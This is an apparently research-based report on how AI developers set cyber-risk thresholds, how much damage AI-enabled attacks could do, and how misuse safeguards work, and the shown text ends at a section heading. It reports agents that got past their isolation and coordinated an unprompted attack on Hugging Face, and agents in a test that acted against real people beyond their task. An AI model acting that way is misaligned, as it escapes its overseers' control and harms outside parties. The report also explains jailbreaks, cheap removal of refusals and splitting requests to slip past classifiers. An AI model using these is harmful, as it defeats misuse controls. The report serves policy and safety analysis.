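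A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The developer can calculate this before training begins, and an outsider can verify it fairly easily. But a smaller model trained mainly on code may be more useful to an intruder than a larger one trained mainly on novels. The Forum suggests using compute to select models for closer review, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether their relevant abilities differ materially.

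Risk thresholds combine the size of a harm with its likelihood. If a model created a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion attack, the expected loss would be $500 million a year. Risk thresholds come closest to what a regulator wants to know, but the likelihood is mostly guesswork. Nuclear engineers can draw on records of how often pumps and valves fail, while AI developers rely largely on expert opinion. If the experts were wrong by a factor of ten, the expected loss could be $50 million or $5 billion a year. Writing the estimate down can still help, because two experts who disagree can see whether they differ about the attacker, the defences or the damage.

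A developer using an outcome threshold starts from the harm and works backwards. Meta identifies outcomes it must prevent, develops scenarios that could lead to them, and assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any scenario. It takes this approach because, it says, catastrophic outcomes stay the same while models' abilities change. The scenarios are the weak point, since Meta admits it cannot claim to have anticipated them all.

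Capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold for cyber risk. They are easier to test than risk estimates and track danger more closely than compute thresholds do, but a test result does not directly show how much damage a model could cause. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, raises the question of what companies' tests of skills such as vulnerability discovery imply about the overall risk from cyberattacks. The answer depends partly on factors outside the model. A model that finds faults in hospital software is more dangerous when hospitals take six months to install a patch than when they take six days, even though its test score is the same.

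OpenAI has since applied its highest cyber threshold, Critical, to its Astra model. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, concluded that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI later gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI said that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the kernel, or core, of the widely used Linux operating system. Those numbers are good evidence of the model's ability, but they do not show that an attacker could use it to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Critical threshold does not require OpenAI to show that.

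Astra's rating also shows a practical problem with fixed tiers, which is that a model can reach the top one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the EU Code's requirement that risk tiers be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold. If Astra has reached that tier too, OpenAI will need to define a higher one.

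After a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must usually still decide whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough to release it. The Forum treats this as a separate threshold. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI has since added procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage of development and deployment, at which reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An auditor could confirm that the review took place, but would need a definition of "sufficient" to judge whether the reviewers were right.

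### Help for non-experts and autonomous attacks

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers' cyber thresholds concern models that significantly help people with little expertise or that can carry out an entire attack alone. Either capability would change who can attack and how often, but neither threshold specifies an amount of damage. A model could meet either one through attacks that do little harm, such as a novice breaking into a small club's network or an agent getting through strong defences to steal trivial data.

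Developers can interpret the word "significantly" in different ways. Suppose two novices in a hundred can break into a practice network with ordinary tools and six can with a model. A company could call that significant because the success rate tripled, or insignificant because 94 novices still fail. Other companies write "meaningful" or "material", which are no clearer. The Forum accepts that developers must use their own judgement and that this makes their results hard to compare.

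Some companies do specify the attacker. Amazon's example of a moderately skilled attacker is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. But most thresholds leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although the Forum notes that these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's threshold is an exception, since a model can reach its Critical level by enabling expert attackers to carry out novel strategies against hardened targets.

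"Hardened" is similarly unclear. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, and Critical, the next threshold up, refers to "hardened" ones. A bank that patches its servers within a week and requires two-factor authentication is probably hardened. A water company is harder to classify if it does both in its offices but runs its pumps on equipment it cannot patch. The Forum finds little agreement on best practice in security, and today's best practice may be ordinary in three years.

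Meta has changed this part of its definition from the compromise of a corporate network with best-practice protection, such as full patching, to the compromise of an environment with security "typical for that class". Such an environment will usually be easier to attack, so the new threshold should catch less capable models. It is also closer to the conditions in which many potential victims work. Another of Meta's scenarios has a measurable threshold. The model must find and exploit vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find, and do so for significantly less cost or time.

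A developer also has to decide what to compare the model with. Amazon's threshold concerns uplift beyond publicly available research and tools, which improve every year as other companies release models. The Forum warns that a moving comparison can lead to "risk creep". If each of five successive models made attackers 10% more effective than the one before, a developer might dismiss each increase as too small to matter, even though attackers would end up 61% more effective. Meta avoids this by comparing with what attackers could do without frontier AI. But with a fixed comparison, a developer may have to restrict a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

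### The $100 billion attack and the $10 billion attack

One way to limit costly controls to the gravest danger is to tie them to a very destructive scenario. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion of economic damage, and estimates that this would take a week-long blackout for about 100 million people. That is less than the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although the attack might still qualify because of the deaths.

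GovAI concludes that the scenario is a poor trigger for burdensome controls designed specifically against it. Its analysis found no single missing technical skill that a developer could test for, because the main obstacle is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI adds that a model that gave less skilled attackers this capacity would probably create more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already have it, but fear of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain them outside an active conflict, so it is unclear how making the attack easier would change the risk. A $10 billion attack appears to be qualitatively easier, and GovAI suggests that it may provide more useful capability thresholds.

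The point about less skilled attackers is only partly convincing. If a model posed a worse danger in biology, its developer would probably already have strong controls, but those controls might not prevent cyberattacks. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens would not stop someone from using the model to attack a power company. The argument works better for broad measures, such as withholding the model from the public, which reduce both dangers.

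Fear of retaliation is also an uncertain protection. It is weakest during a war, when a state has the most reason to attack an enemy's grid. Neither half of GovAI's argument clearly applies to a smaller state that lacks the capacity today and has less to lose than a great power. A model's help could give such a state the capacity it lacks.

Damage of $10 billion is a better trigger for controls than $100 billion. If $10 billion attacks are more than ten times as likely as $100 billion ones, they account for more of the expected damage. Controls that prevent the smaller attack should also hinder the larger one, which requires more of the same coordination. A $100 billion trigger would not protect against the smaller attacks in the same way, because a model could help with many of them before it was capable enough to reach the higher threshold.

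More models would cross the lower threshold, and sooner, so more defenders would face restrictions on tools they need. Past attacks have also caused damage on this scale. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion, and the attackers did not need a modern AI model. A threshold at that level therefore has to specify who could newly carry out such an attack with AI, or how much less it would cost them, because the damage alone would not show that AI had added anything. Developers would still have to work out which abilities make a $10 billion attack possible. GovAI would keep the larger scenario to help understand the range of risks to infrastructure, which is a reasonable use.

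### Many moderate attacks

Suppose a model helps novices carry out 4,000 ransomware attacks in a year, each costing a company like the furniture distributor $3 million. The total damage is $12 billion, more than that of the grid attack GovAI prefers as a trigger, but each attack falls far below California's $1 billion threshold.

Company policies mostly exclude gradual harm on purpose. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's framework both limit their scope to harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", and Meta handles gradual harms through other processes. This is sensible because when losses mount over a year, insurers can raise their standards, companies can install patches and the developer can close accounts. There is no time for this if systems at thousands of companies fail on the same morning, and all the companies then need the same repair specialists.

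But that reasoning holds only if somebody notices the pattern. The victims of 4,000 separate attacks may never learn that the attackers used the same model, and the developer may be the only party with records that could connect them. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to treat uplift that creates many novice attackers, as opposed to uplift that helps one attacker carry out an enormous attack.

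Gradual harm is hard to exclude, as Meta's own list shows. Its third cyber outcome is mass fraud, including scams in which criminals spend weeks winning a victim's trust. These losses build up one victim at a time, but they can add up to the "significant financial loss" that Meta counts as catastrophic. It is hard to see why 4,000 ransomware attacks should be treated differently. OpenAI's governance framework partly covers gradual harm, because one sign of its middle capability tier is an ability to automate existing cyberattacks and increase their volume, but its damage figure still applies to a single incident.

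The phrase "single incident" is unclear. If one group exploits the same fault at 10,000 companies over a weekend, a lawyer could count one incident or 10,000. Counting each victim separately would exclude the kind of attack made easier by AI agents that work fast and can run continuously. A better rule would add together the damage from attacks that share an operator or an exploit and occur within a stated period, such as 90 days. That rule would still miss attacks by unrelated novices, so a developer that wanted to cover them would need a separate annual total for all attacks in which its model played a material part.

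### What an auditor would need

Khan complains that OpenAI's federal proposal never defines "severe risk", and most of these texts have a milder version of the same problem. An auditor can't decide whether a model "significantly" helps a novice attack a "hardened" target until someone defines those words as conditions that two people would check the same way.

A developer might specify that the novices have worked in general IT but have no security training, and that they have two weeks. The comparison group gets search engines and the AI models that were public on a fixed date. The target is a practice network that has all patches from the past 30 days and requires two-factor authentication at every login. The model crosses the threshold if the novices who use it succeed at least twice as often as the comparison group. Two auditors with the same results would agree on whether the model had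 crossed the threshold, even though experts could dispute each of these numbers.

To connect the test to the damage, the developer would then have to explain how many real organisations resemble the practice network, what would stop working if attackers entered them, and how the losses could reach the stated figure. The definition would have to say whether lost business counts, over what period separate attacks are counted together, and whether an attack counts when a person directs it. Without that explanation, an auditor could confirm the test result but not its connection to catastrophic damage.

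Test results will often be unclear, so the definition also needs a rule for handling them. OpenAI writes that some evaluations can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that failing to rule it out does not prove the model has reached it. As a precaution, OpenAI has sometimes treated such models as if they had. A developer should commit to a rule like that before testing begins. Otherwise, if the threshold is that novices succeed twice as often with the model's help and the trial shows 1.9 times, a company due to launch in three weeks will probably find reasons to treat the model as below the threshold.

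## Whether AI misuse could cause damage on that scale

No recorded cyberattack has come close to causing $100 billion of damage, and nobody has publicly traced even a $10 billion attack to the use of AI. The evidence on whether AI could cause damage on that scale comes from detailed scenarios, tests on simulated networks and reports of real attacks.

### NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's grid

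NotPetya, a malware attack that began in June 2017, caused about $10 billion in losses across many companies worldwide. Its makers released it through an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used, and it spread by itself to foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. One of them, the Danish shipping line Maersk, took about ten days to rebuild its computer network and put its losses at up to $300 million. The malware looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military.

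Attacks on electricity supplies have done much less damage. On 23 December 2015 intruders struck three Ukrainian distribution companies within half an hour and cut power to more than 225,000 people, according to a US investigation reported by Claims Journal (2016). The power was off for only several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Engineers went to the substations and switched it back on by hand, though the companies were still working under constraints more than two months later. A year after the first attack, another cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. In December 2025 Poland stopped a major attack on its grid, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*.

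The US investigators described the 2015 attack as coordinated and highly sophisticated, but the power was out only until engineers arrived to restore it. To cause a much larger loss, an attacker would have to cut the supply and also stop people from restoring it.

### A week without power for 100 million people

According to GovAI, the week-long blackout in its $100 billion scenario would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. A rough check is to compare the number of people affected multiplied by the hours they spend without power. In the scenario, 100 million people lose power for 168 hours, for a total of 16.8 billion person-hours. If everyone affected by the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid was without power for six hours, that blackout came to 1.35 million person-hours, making the scenario about 12,400 times larger.

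The six hours are a guess, and with three hours the ratio would be about 25,000. Some accounts count 225,000 customers instead of people. If each customer was a household of two or three, the ratio would fall to about 5,000. All these figures are close enough to 10,000 to support GovAI's description.

The result also depends heavily on how long the outage lasts. An attacker who repeated the Ukrainian attack 444 times on the same day would cut power to 100 million people, but if engineers restored it in six hours, the disruption would be less than 4% of that in GovAI's scenario.

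GovAI examined two ways to make a blackout last. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or set off a cascade of failures and keep it going while engineers tried to restart the grid. In both cases, the main obstacle is coordinating attacks on many targets. Grid companies use different equipment and procedures, so what an attacker learns about one may be of little use against another. The attacker also has to stay undetected in all of them until the attack begins, and one engineer who noticed the intrusion could warn the other companies.

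A model that only finds software flaws faster would reduce this difficulty slightly, but many agents that could each study a target and follow a common plan would reduce it much more. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that autonomous cyber-weapons of this general kind, built for armed forces, are a credible route to catastrophe. Their conclusion is compatible with GovAI's if such agents can take over the coordination that now requires a large and experienced organisation.

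The scenario's estimate of economic losses is less certain than its estimate of the number of people affected. In an earlier study, Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined an attack that left 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., without power. They put the economic losses at as much as a trillion dollars, according to Insurance Journal. That is up to ten times GovAI's figure for nearly the same number of people. A longer blackout or a broader count of knock-on losses could explain the difference.

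GovAI's figures imply that a blackout costs about $6 per person per hour. At that rate, a $10 billion attack would have to cut power to 10 million people for a week, or to 100 million for about 17 hours. This estimate is rough because each additional hour probably costs more, as food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel. Either blackout would cause more than a thousand times the disruption of the 2015 blackout, so $10 billion is far more damage than any past cyberattack on a power grid has caused. NotPetya caused that much damage because it hit many companies in many industries at once.

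### Estimating the harm from more common attacks

Ordinary cyberattacks are frequent enough for researchers to estimate their cost from past cases. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The attacks they cover include amateur phishing, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies four inputs:

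expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The attacker has to get through every necessary stage, so the chance of success is the product of the probabilities of getting through each one. The stages come from the ATT&CK matrix, and each probability assumes the attacker got through the previous stage.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate ransomware attacks on small companies. An attack has to get through four stages. Without AI, the chances of success at each stage are 50%, 50%, 40% and 50%, so 5% of attempts succeed. AI raises the chance at the third stage to 64%, which raises the overall success rate to 8%.

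| Input (all numbers invented) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected annual harm | $100 million | $360 million |

No input rises by more than 60%, but expected harm is 3.6 times as high. Tests of a single skill can therefore miss much of AI's effect.

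Murray and colleagues took the inputs for a world without useful AI from crime data, past cases and experts' reviews. To estimate AI's effect, they asked experts how each input would change if an AI model could solve a given benchmark task. The tasks were hacking-competition puzzles and real vulnerabilities from companies' reward programmes. Nine of the 43 experts invited took part, and they covered one risk model, ransomware against small companies. Each expert gave best guesses with plausible ranges, then revised them after a workshop discussion. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, answer as five different experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. A computer simulation then drew repeatedly from the ranges to produce a distribution for the total harm.

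With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models. It fell in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the narrow ranges these experts gave. In the one model both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase, in places by more than a factor of ten. If the humans were right, the other eight results may be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

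The method is also of little use for estimating the risk of catastrophe. An expected harm of $100 million a year could mean 50 attacks that cost $2 million each, or a 1% chance of one attack that costs $10 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare disasters may account for much of the expected harm and that they did not model them separately. They also left out any improvement in defences and assumed that attackers could use the AI without restrictions, both of which would make the estimates too high. However, the AI systems they considered are now more than a year old, which may make the estimates too low for current systems.

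### What models can do in tests

Since that work, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested newer models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people or models practise attacks. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. The full attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

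AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. On both ranges, the model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack on a neglected network by itself, but weaker evidence that it could do the same to a company whose staff would notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines.

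AISI also measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

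These estimates come from self-contained exercises, and AISI used experts' guesses for the human times on more than half of them. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the exercises can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, so the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. Lyptus Research, a separate group that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

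According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models released that year, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no route that its builders had deliberately left open. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and that a technical fault cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

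GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A hundred such runs would cost less than $17,000, so computing costs would not stop an attacker from trying a model on many networks.

AISI's caveats are substantial. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automated protection, but no security team watched it or responded. Some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but the lack of old equipment may have made the network harder to enter, because old and forgotten equipment usually helps an intruder.

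Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. But he warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The test provides little direct evidence of how much the models would help a human attacker, because AISI did not measure this.

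The Zero Energy test gives some outside support for OpenAI's September rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical, but it covers only one network. Neither shows that Astra could keep a power grid out of action. The network represents a commercial research company, and controlling that company's computers falls far short of controlling turbines and substations.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is evidence of what agents can do outside a simulation, although it was not misuse, because nobody had told them to do it. According to the Center for AI Safety, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided the work into eight parts, and one agent assigned tasks to others to avoid duplicating work.

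The incident is relevant to GovAI's grid scenario because 700 agents coordinated without human direction. If a person gave similar agents a list of targets, the agents might do some of the organising that now takes a large team. But all 700 worked on a single company, and some got in each other's way. An attack on a grid would require agents to coordinate across many unfamiliar organisations and stay hidden for much longer.

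AISI also had a smaller incident, in which agents in one of its cyber tests used their internet access to act against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its evaluations by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### How attackers have used AI

The best-known case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points. Claude's output also contained errors, such as supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

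Some security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders usually share, such as the addresses an intruder used, so outsiders could not check the story or search their own networks for the same group. Critics also noted that the group relied on familiar tools and succeeded against few of its targets, and they questioned how Anthropic arrived at its percentage. Anthropic later corrected a statement that had greatly exaggerated the attack's speed. The company had the records, but it also had a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful and its monitoring as effective.

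In November 2026 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, said it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, but it gave no total. CISA added that the agents let attackers work faster and reach more organisations, but do not change their methods or the vulnerabilities they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

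Two weeks earlier, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a security-testing tool that attackers had misused. In some incidents, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). Switzerland has confirmed the first five attacks in the country that used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). These reports make Anthropic's general claim more believable, but they do not confirm the details of its case.

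The attacks closest to a catastrophe have been on utilities. In July 2026 hackers attacked more than 100 American water facilities, and intruders shut down a British power plant for four days. The Center for AI Safety reports that experts suspect an Iranian group in both cases and that CISA found AI-generated code being used against the kind of equipment involved. According to an analysis it cites by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, water systems have become more attractive targets. Each facility serves so few people that attacking it used to be a poor use of a skilled person's time, but if AI does most of the work, an attacker can try hundreds at once.

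GovAI describes this kind of coordination as the main obstacle, although water facilities are small and often poorly defended. The harm has so far been limited. Other plants can often make up for the loss of one power station, so a four-day shutdown need not cut off any customers. In January attackers used Claude to look for a way into the control systems of a Mexican water utility but got no further than finding some monitoring screens, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The study in that title, by the security company Frenos, tested only whether models could write attack plans from information Frenos supplied. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker would not have had.

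The number of attacks is also rising, but it was rising before AI agents were common. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of 36% a year. It counted about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of 10,000 a year, 41% more than in 2025. None of the cases it analysed was a fully automated AI attack, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of a Financial Times analysis. If AI had already transformed extortion, the 2026 increase would probably be further above the earlier trend.

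### Who has both the means and a motive

Criminals carry out most of these attacks for money, and a week-long blackout would bring them little ransom and the full attention of the American government. They are more likely to cause a catastrophe by accident or through a supplier that many companies share. The FBI described an intrusion at one supplier, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, that led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 of its customers. If each of them had lost $2 million, as in the hypothetical ransomware attack, the total would have been $4.5 billion, nearly half the cost of NotPetya. An attack on several hospitals at once could also cause 50 deaths long before it caused $1 billion of damage.

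Terrorists are more likely than states to want mass harm for its own sake. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that they may also be more willing to attack critical infrastructure, because they are less accountable and less worried about retaliation. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* predicts that AI may allow terrorists and even individuals to carry out large attacks. It cites Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises. This is weak evidence that a small group could cause a national blackout, because the exercises test skills separately and the group would still lack the organisation that GovAI considers the main constraint. The group would need AI agents that could supply both the organisation and the technical skill, and nobody has demonstrated such agents against a defended target.

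The most capable states may already be able to cause damage on that scale, but they have more to lose. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that other governments know the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not only in cyberspace. Axios' *The Big One* quotes several former officials who thought accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Nakasone said a state already inside a food or water system could lose control of an AI agent and unintentionally cause a failure.

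Fear of retaliation has not entirely stopped states from attacking infrastructure. Ukraine was already in conflict with Russia at the time of the 2015 blackout, but Poland was not at war when someone attacked its grid ten years later, and neither was Britain when its power plant shut down. Deterrence seems to limit the size of attacks more than their number. It also works only if the victim can identify the attacker. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that AI could make attacks stealthier and so weaken the threat of retaliation. Of the officials Axios interviewed, former CIA director Michael Hayden was the most certain that an attack of unprecedented scale would come. He named Russia as a possible culprit because he considers it more desperate than China.

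A state could cause $10 billion of damage without intending to, as may have happened with NotPetya in 2017. Its makers released it in Ukraine, but it was built to spread by itself and reached other countries. An AI agent that chooses its own route from one network to the next could be just as hard to contain. A government that would never order an attack on American hospitals might still order a smaller attack that spread to them.

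## Whether controls on a model's use can stop attackers

Developers do not expect their controls to stop every attacker. OpenAI writes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for that model, that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. A universal jailbreak is one that an attacker can reuse for many different forbidden requests. OpenAI aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort, so the value of the controls depends on how much time and effort it takes and which attackers can commit that much.

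GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, covers five kinds of safeguard. Developers can filter a model's training data or train the model further to change its behavior. Once people are using the model, developers can monitor that use and restrict access. The review also counts testing before release as a safeguard, because the results affect how a developer releases a model and which protections it adds.

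### Training a model to refuse

A model trained only on a large body of text has no rules about what it should help with. Developers add them through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, people or another AI system compare the model's answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. For example, a security expert might prefer an answer that explains how a type of database flaw arises and how to fix it over one that gives detailed instructions for exploiting it.

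The preferred answer in that example is a safe completion, which gives the useful part of what the user asked for and leaves out the dangerous part. This suits security questions better than a flat refusal. If a student asks how ransomware spreads, the model can give an explanation that would help protect a network, but it refuses requests for working ransomware.

Refusal training catches plainly worded harmful requests, and it works in every product that uses the model. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, it changes the model's surface behaviour, not its underlying ability. A user who reframes a harmful request may still get an answer. Anyone who can retrain the model may be able to undo its refusals with little data, sometimes only dozens of examples.

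### Removing dangerous knowledge

A jailbreak cannot extract harmful knowledge that a model never learned. Developers can therefore use keyword filters or classifiers to remove documents such as detailed descriptions of attack methods from the training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how developers control models, explains that a model cannot produce information missing from its original training unless someone teaches it that information later or includes it in the request. This exception matters for agents because an agent with a web browser can look up much of what a filter removed.

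Deciding what to remove is also hard in cybersecurity because much of the material is dual use. The Forum warns that removing all of it would make models much less useful for legitimate work. It adds that a model may work out dangerous information by combining harmless information, and that a model that is very good at programming already has much of what it needs to find faults in programs.

More precise filtering of training data may help. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026, reports that removing individual tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, works better than removing whole documents. A developer can also choose not to train a model in offensive skills. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks this partly explains why Anthropic's Opus 5 is weaker at attacks than its general ability would suggest. If he is right, developers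 can separate offensive skill from programming skill to some extent.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training, which would be cheaper than training a new model on filtered data. In its report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum describes unlearning as largely experimental and not widely used against offensive cyber capabilities. The Forum also notes that people may be able to restore the lost ability with a small dataset, and that a model may reconstruct what was removed from related knowledge that remains.

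### Classifiers and probes

Other controls leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. The simplest is a prompted classifier, a general language model instructed to look for signs of misuse. A developer can set one up quickly, but having a second large model read every exchange is slow and expensive.

A trained classifier is usually cheaper to run. The developer collects thousands of requests, labels each as malicious or legitimate, and trains a model to estimate the probability that a new request is malicious. The developer then chooses a cut-off probability above which the classifier intervenes. A cut-off of 30% will catch more attackers than one of 80%, but it will also interrupt more honest users. Labels for cybersecurity requests can be unreliable, because experts who see only the text may disagree about whether a request is malicious.

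A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Because the model already computes these, a probe requires little extra computation, and it can flag misuse before the model finishes its answer. However, according to the Forum's report, developers usually have to retrain probes for each version of a model, and probes may not detect unfamiliar kinds of misuse.

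Companies now combine these tools. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind run a probe first and use a classifier that needs more compute only when the probe raises an alarm. When the activations look suspicious, OpenAI's system for Astra can pause an answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. A second model compares flagged conversations with a written list of threats and blocks those in the high-risk categories. For users without trusted access, these categories include large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities.

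### Why cyber is harder than biology

An administrator at the furniture distributor might ask a model whether anyone could exploit the fault in the old server, because taking it offline would stop orders for a day. An intruder might ask the same question in the same words. The difference is who owns the server, and the request does not contain reliable evidence of that. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, a threat-intelligence team, says he finds it hard to see how to support legitimate vulnerability research and keep criminals from doing the same.

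Biology has dual-use knowledge too, but few people need help making a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block the worst requests without affecting many users. In cybersecurity, however, some people write exploits as an ordinary part of their jobs, because a working exploit proves that a fault is real and needs urgent repair.

A single failure may also matter more in cyber operations than in biology. OpenAI writes that it is less concerned about one biology answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because an attacker would probably need tailored help with many steps, and each request gives the safeguards another chance to stop them. Many cyberattacks take many steps too, but an attacker who has a working exploit can copy it and use it against thousands of machines without asking the model anything more. OpenAI plans for several catastrophic scenarios, including an exploit that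 could spread by itself through a widely used system.

An attacker can also divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless. Programmers often ask for help with listing the computers on a network, copying files between them or encrypting a folder. A classifier that checks one request at a time will label each of these as ordinary work, even if all three belong to a ransomware attack. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes projects that a user spreads across several sessions, accounts, products and tools.

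A provider can avoid judging users' intent by basing its rule on the form of the code they want to search. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, Anthropic lets all users of Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most companies sell software. Developers normally have the source code of their own products, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. This rule is easier to apply than one based on intent, but it lets attackers search open-source software and can stop a hospital from checking a product whose maker will not share the code.

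### Ten million sessions

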